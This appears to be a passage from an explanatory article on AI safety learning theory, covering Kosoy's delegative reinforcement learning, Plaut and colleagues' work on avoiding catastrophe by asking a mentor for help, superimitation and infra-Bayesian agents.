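The adviser may make mistakes, but they must become rarer as the agent plans further ahead. As a commenter explained, an agent planning t steps ahead lets the adviser choose on at most about t^(2/3) of them (10,000 when t is a million). It loses about 1/β each time to the adviser's mistakes, where β is the adviser's rationality. The total loss of t^(2/3)/β approaches zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). A softmax-rational adviser meets this condition in environments where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation.

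The theorem also covers *corrupt* states, in which the adviser's choices are no longer a reliable guide, for example because somebody has tampered with the channel to the adviser, or manipulated or replaced the adviser. For these states, the theorem assumes that the adviser avoids corruption as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards, which Kosoy calls unrealistically strong. It also assumes that there is a way to avoid corruption for a long time without giving up much value.

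An adviser can pass on only what she knows, so if she is uncertain about the environment, the agent can at best approach the policy that is optimal given her beliefs. If she gives no weight to the possibility of a terrace behind the cupboard, the agent is not guaranteed to find it.

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantee holds for any such prior, but how fast the agent learns depends on the prior. The paper leaves open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior. Kosoy's formula with ε and δ answers this for the simple case of two actions and definite predictions.

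The bound on losses in Kosoy's later delegative reinforcement learning applies only when the numbers of hypotheses, states and actions are finite, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019).

### Using similarity to decide when to ask

A learner can also decide when to ask without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume instead that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The learner never sees how risky its actions are and learns only from the mentor's answers. It aims to keep the probability of catastrophe over all steps close to the mentor's.

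Their first theorem is that, in general, a learner that asks on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a learner could master in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes don't occur, the share of steps on which the learner asks and the added risk of catastrophe both approach zero.

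In the office, the assumption lets the helper treat 1 March like 28 February as long as nothing else has changed. The first time the helper controls something valuable, it should ask, because the situation resembles nothing it has asked about. The approach therefore depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The algorithm doesn't need to know how much risk a given difference adds, but there must be a way to describe situations so that small differences are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment. As the number of steps grows, both the number of questions and the lost reward become negligible relative to it.

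### From asking back to inferring goals

Kosoy's research has since moved towards inferring a person's goal and pursuing it better than that person can, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) calls *superimitation*. The machine starts with the person's entire policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise, which is more than it could learn from any number of questions.

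The machine ranks goals higher if the policy achieves them unusually well and they have short descriptions. This would exclude the three degenerate explanations of the woman's behaviour. If she wants nothing, every policy does equally well, so hers does not stand out. If she wants to do exactly what she does, her goal takes about as long to describe as her policy. If she wants the opposite, she does badly at it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, but it adds an assumption about competence and simplicity that cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

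The method should be most accurate for people who already pursue their goals almost perfectly, but these people have the least to gain from a machine's help. To address this, Kosoy proposes giving the machine much more computing power than the person has. A conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour would essentially determine its goal is false as stated, though other versions may hold.

The programme also treats adversarial hypotheses as a sign that the machine's prior differs too much from the user's beliefs, and it relies on infra-Bayesianism where realisability fails. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, which chooses the action with the best worst-case value over a set of imprecise hypotheses. In a test where some probabilities were unknown, it had lower worst-case regret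 than ordinary agents. So far it handles only decisions without states, so it could not represent a teacher who moves between two rooms.
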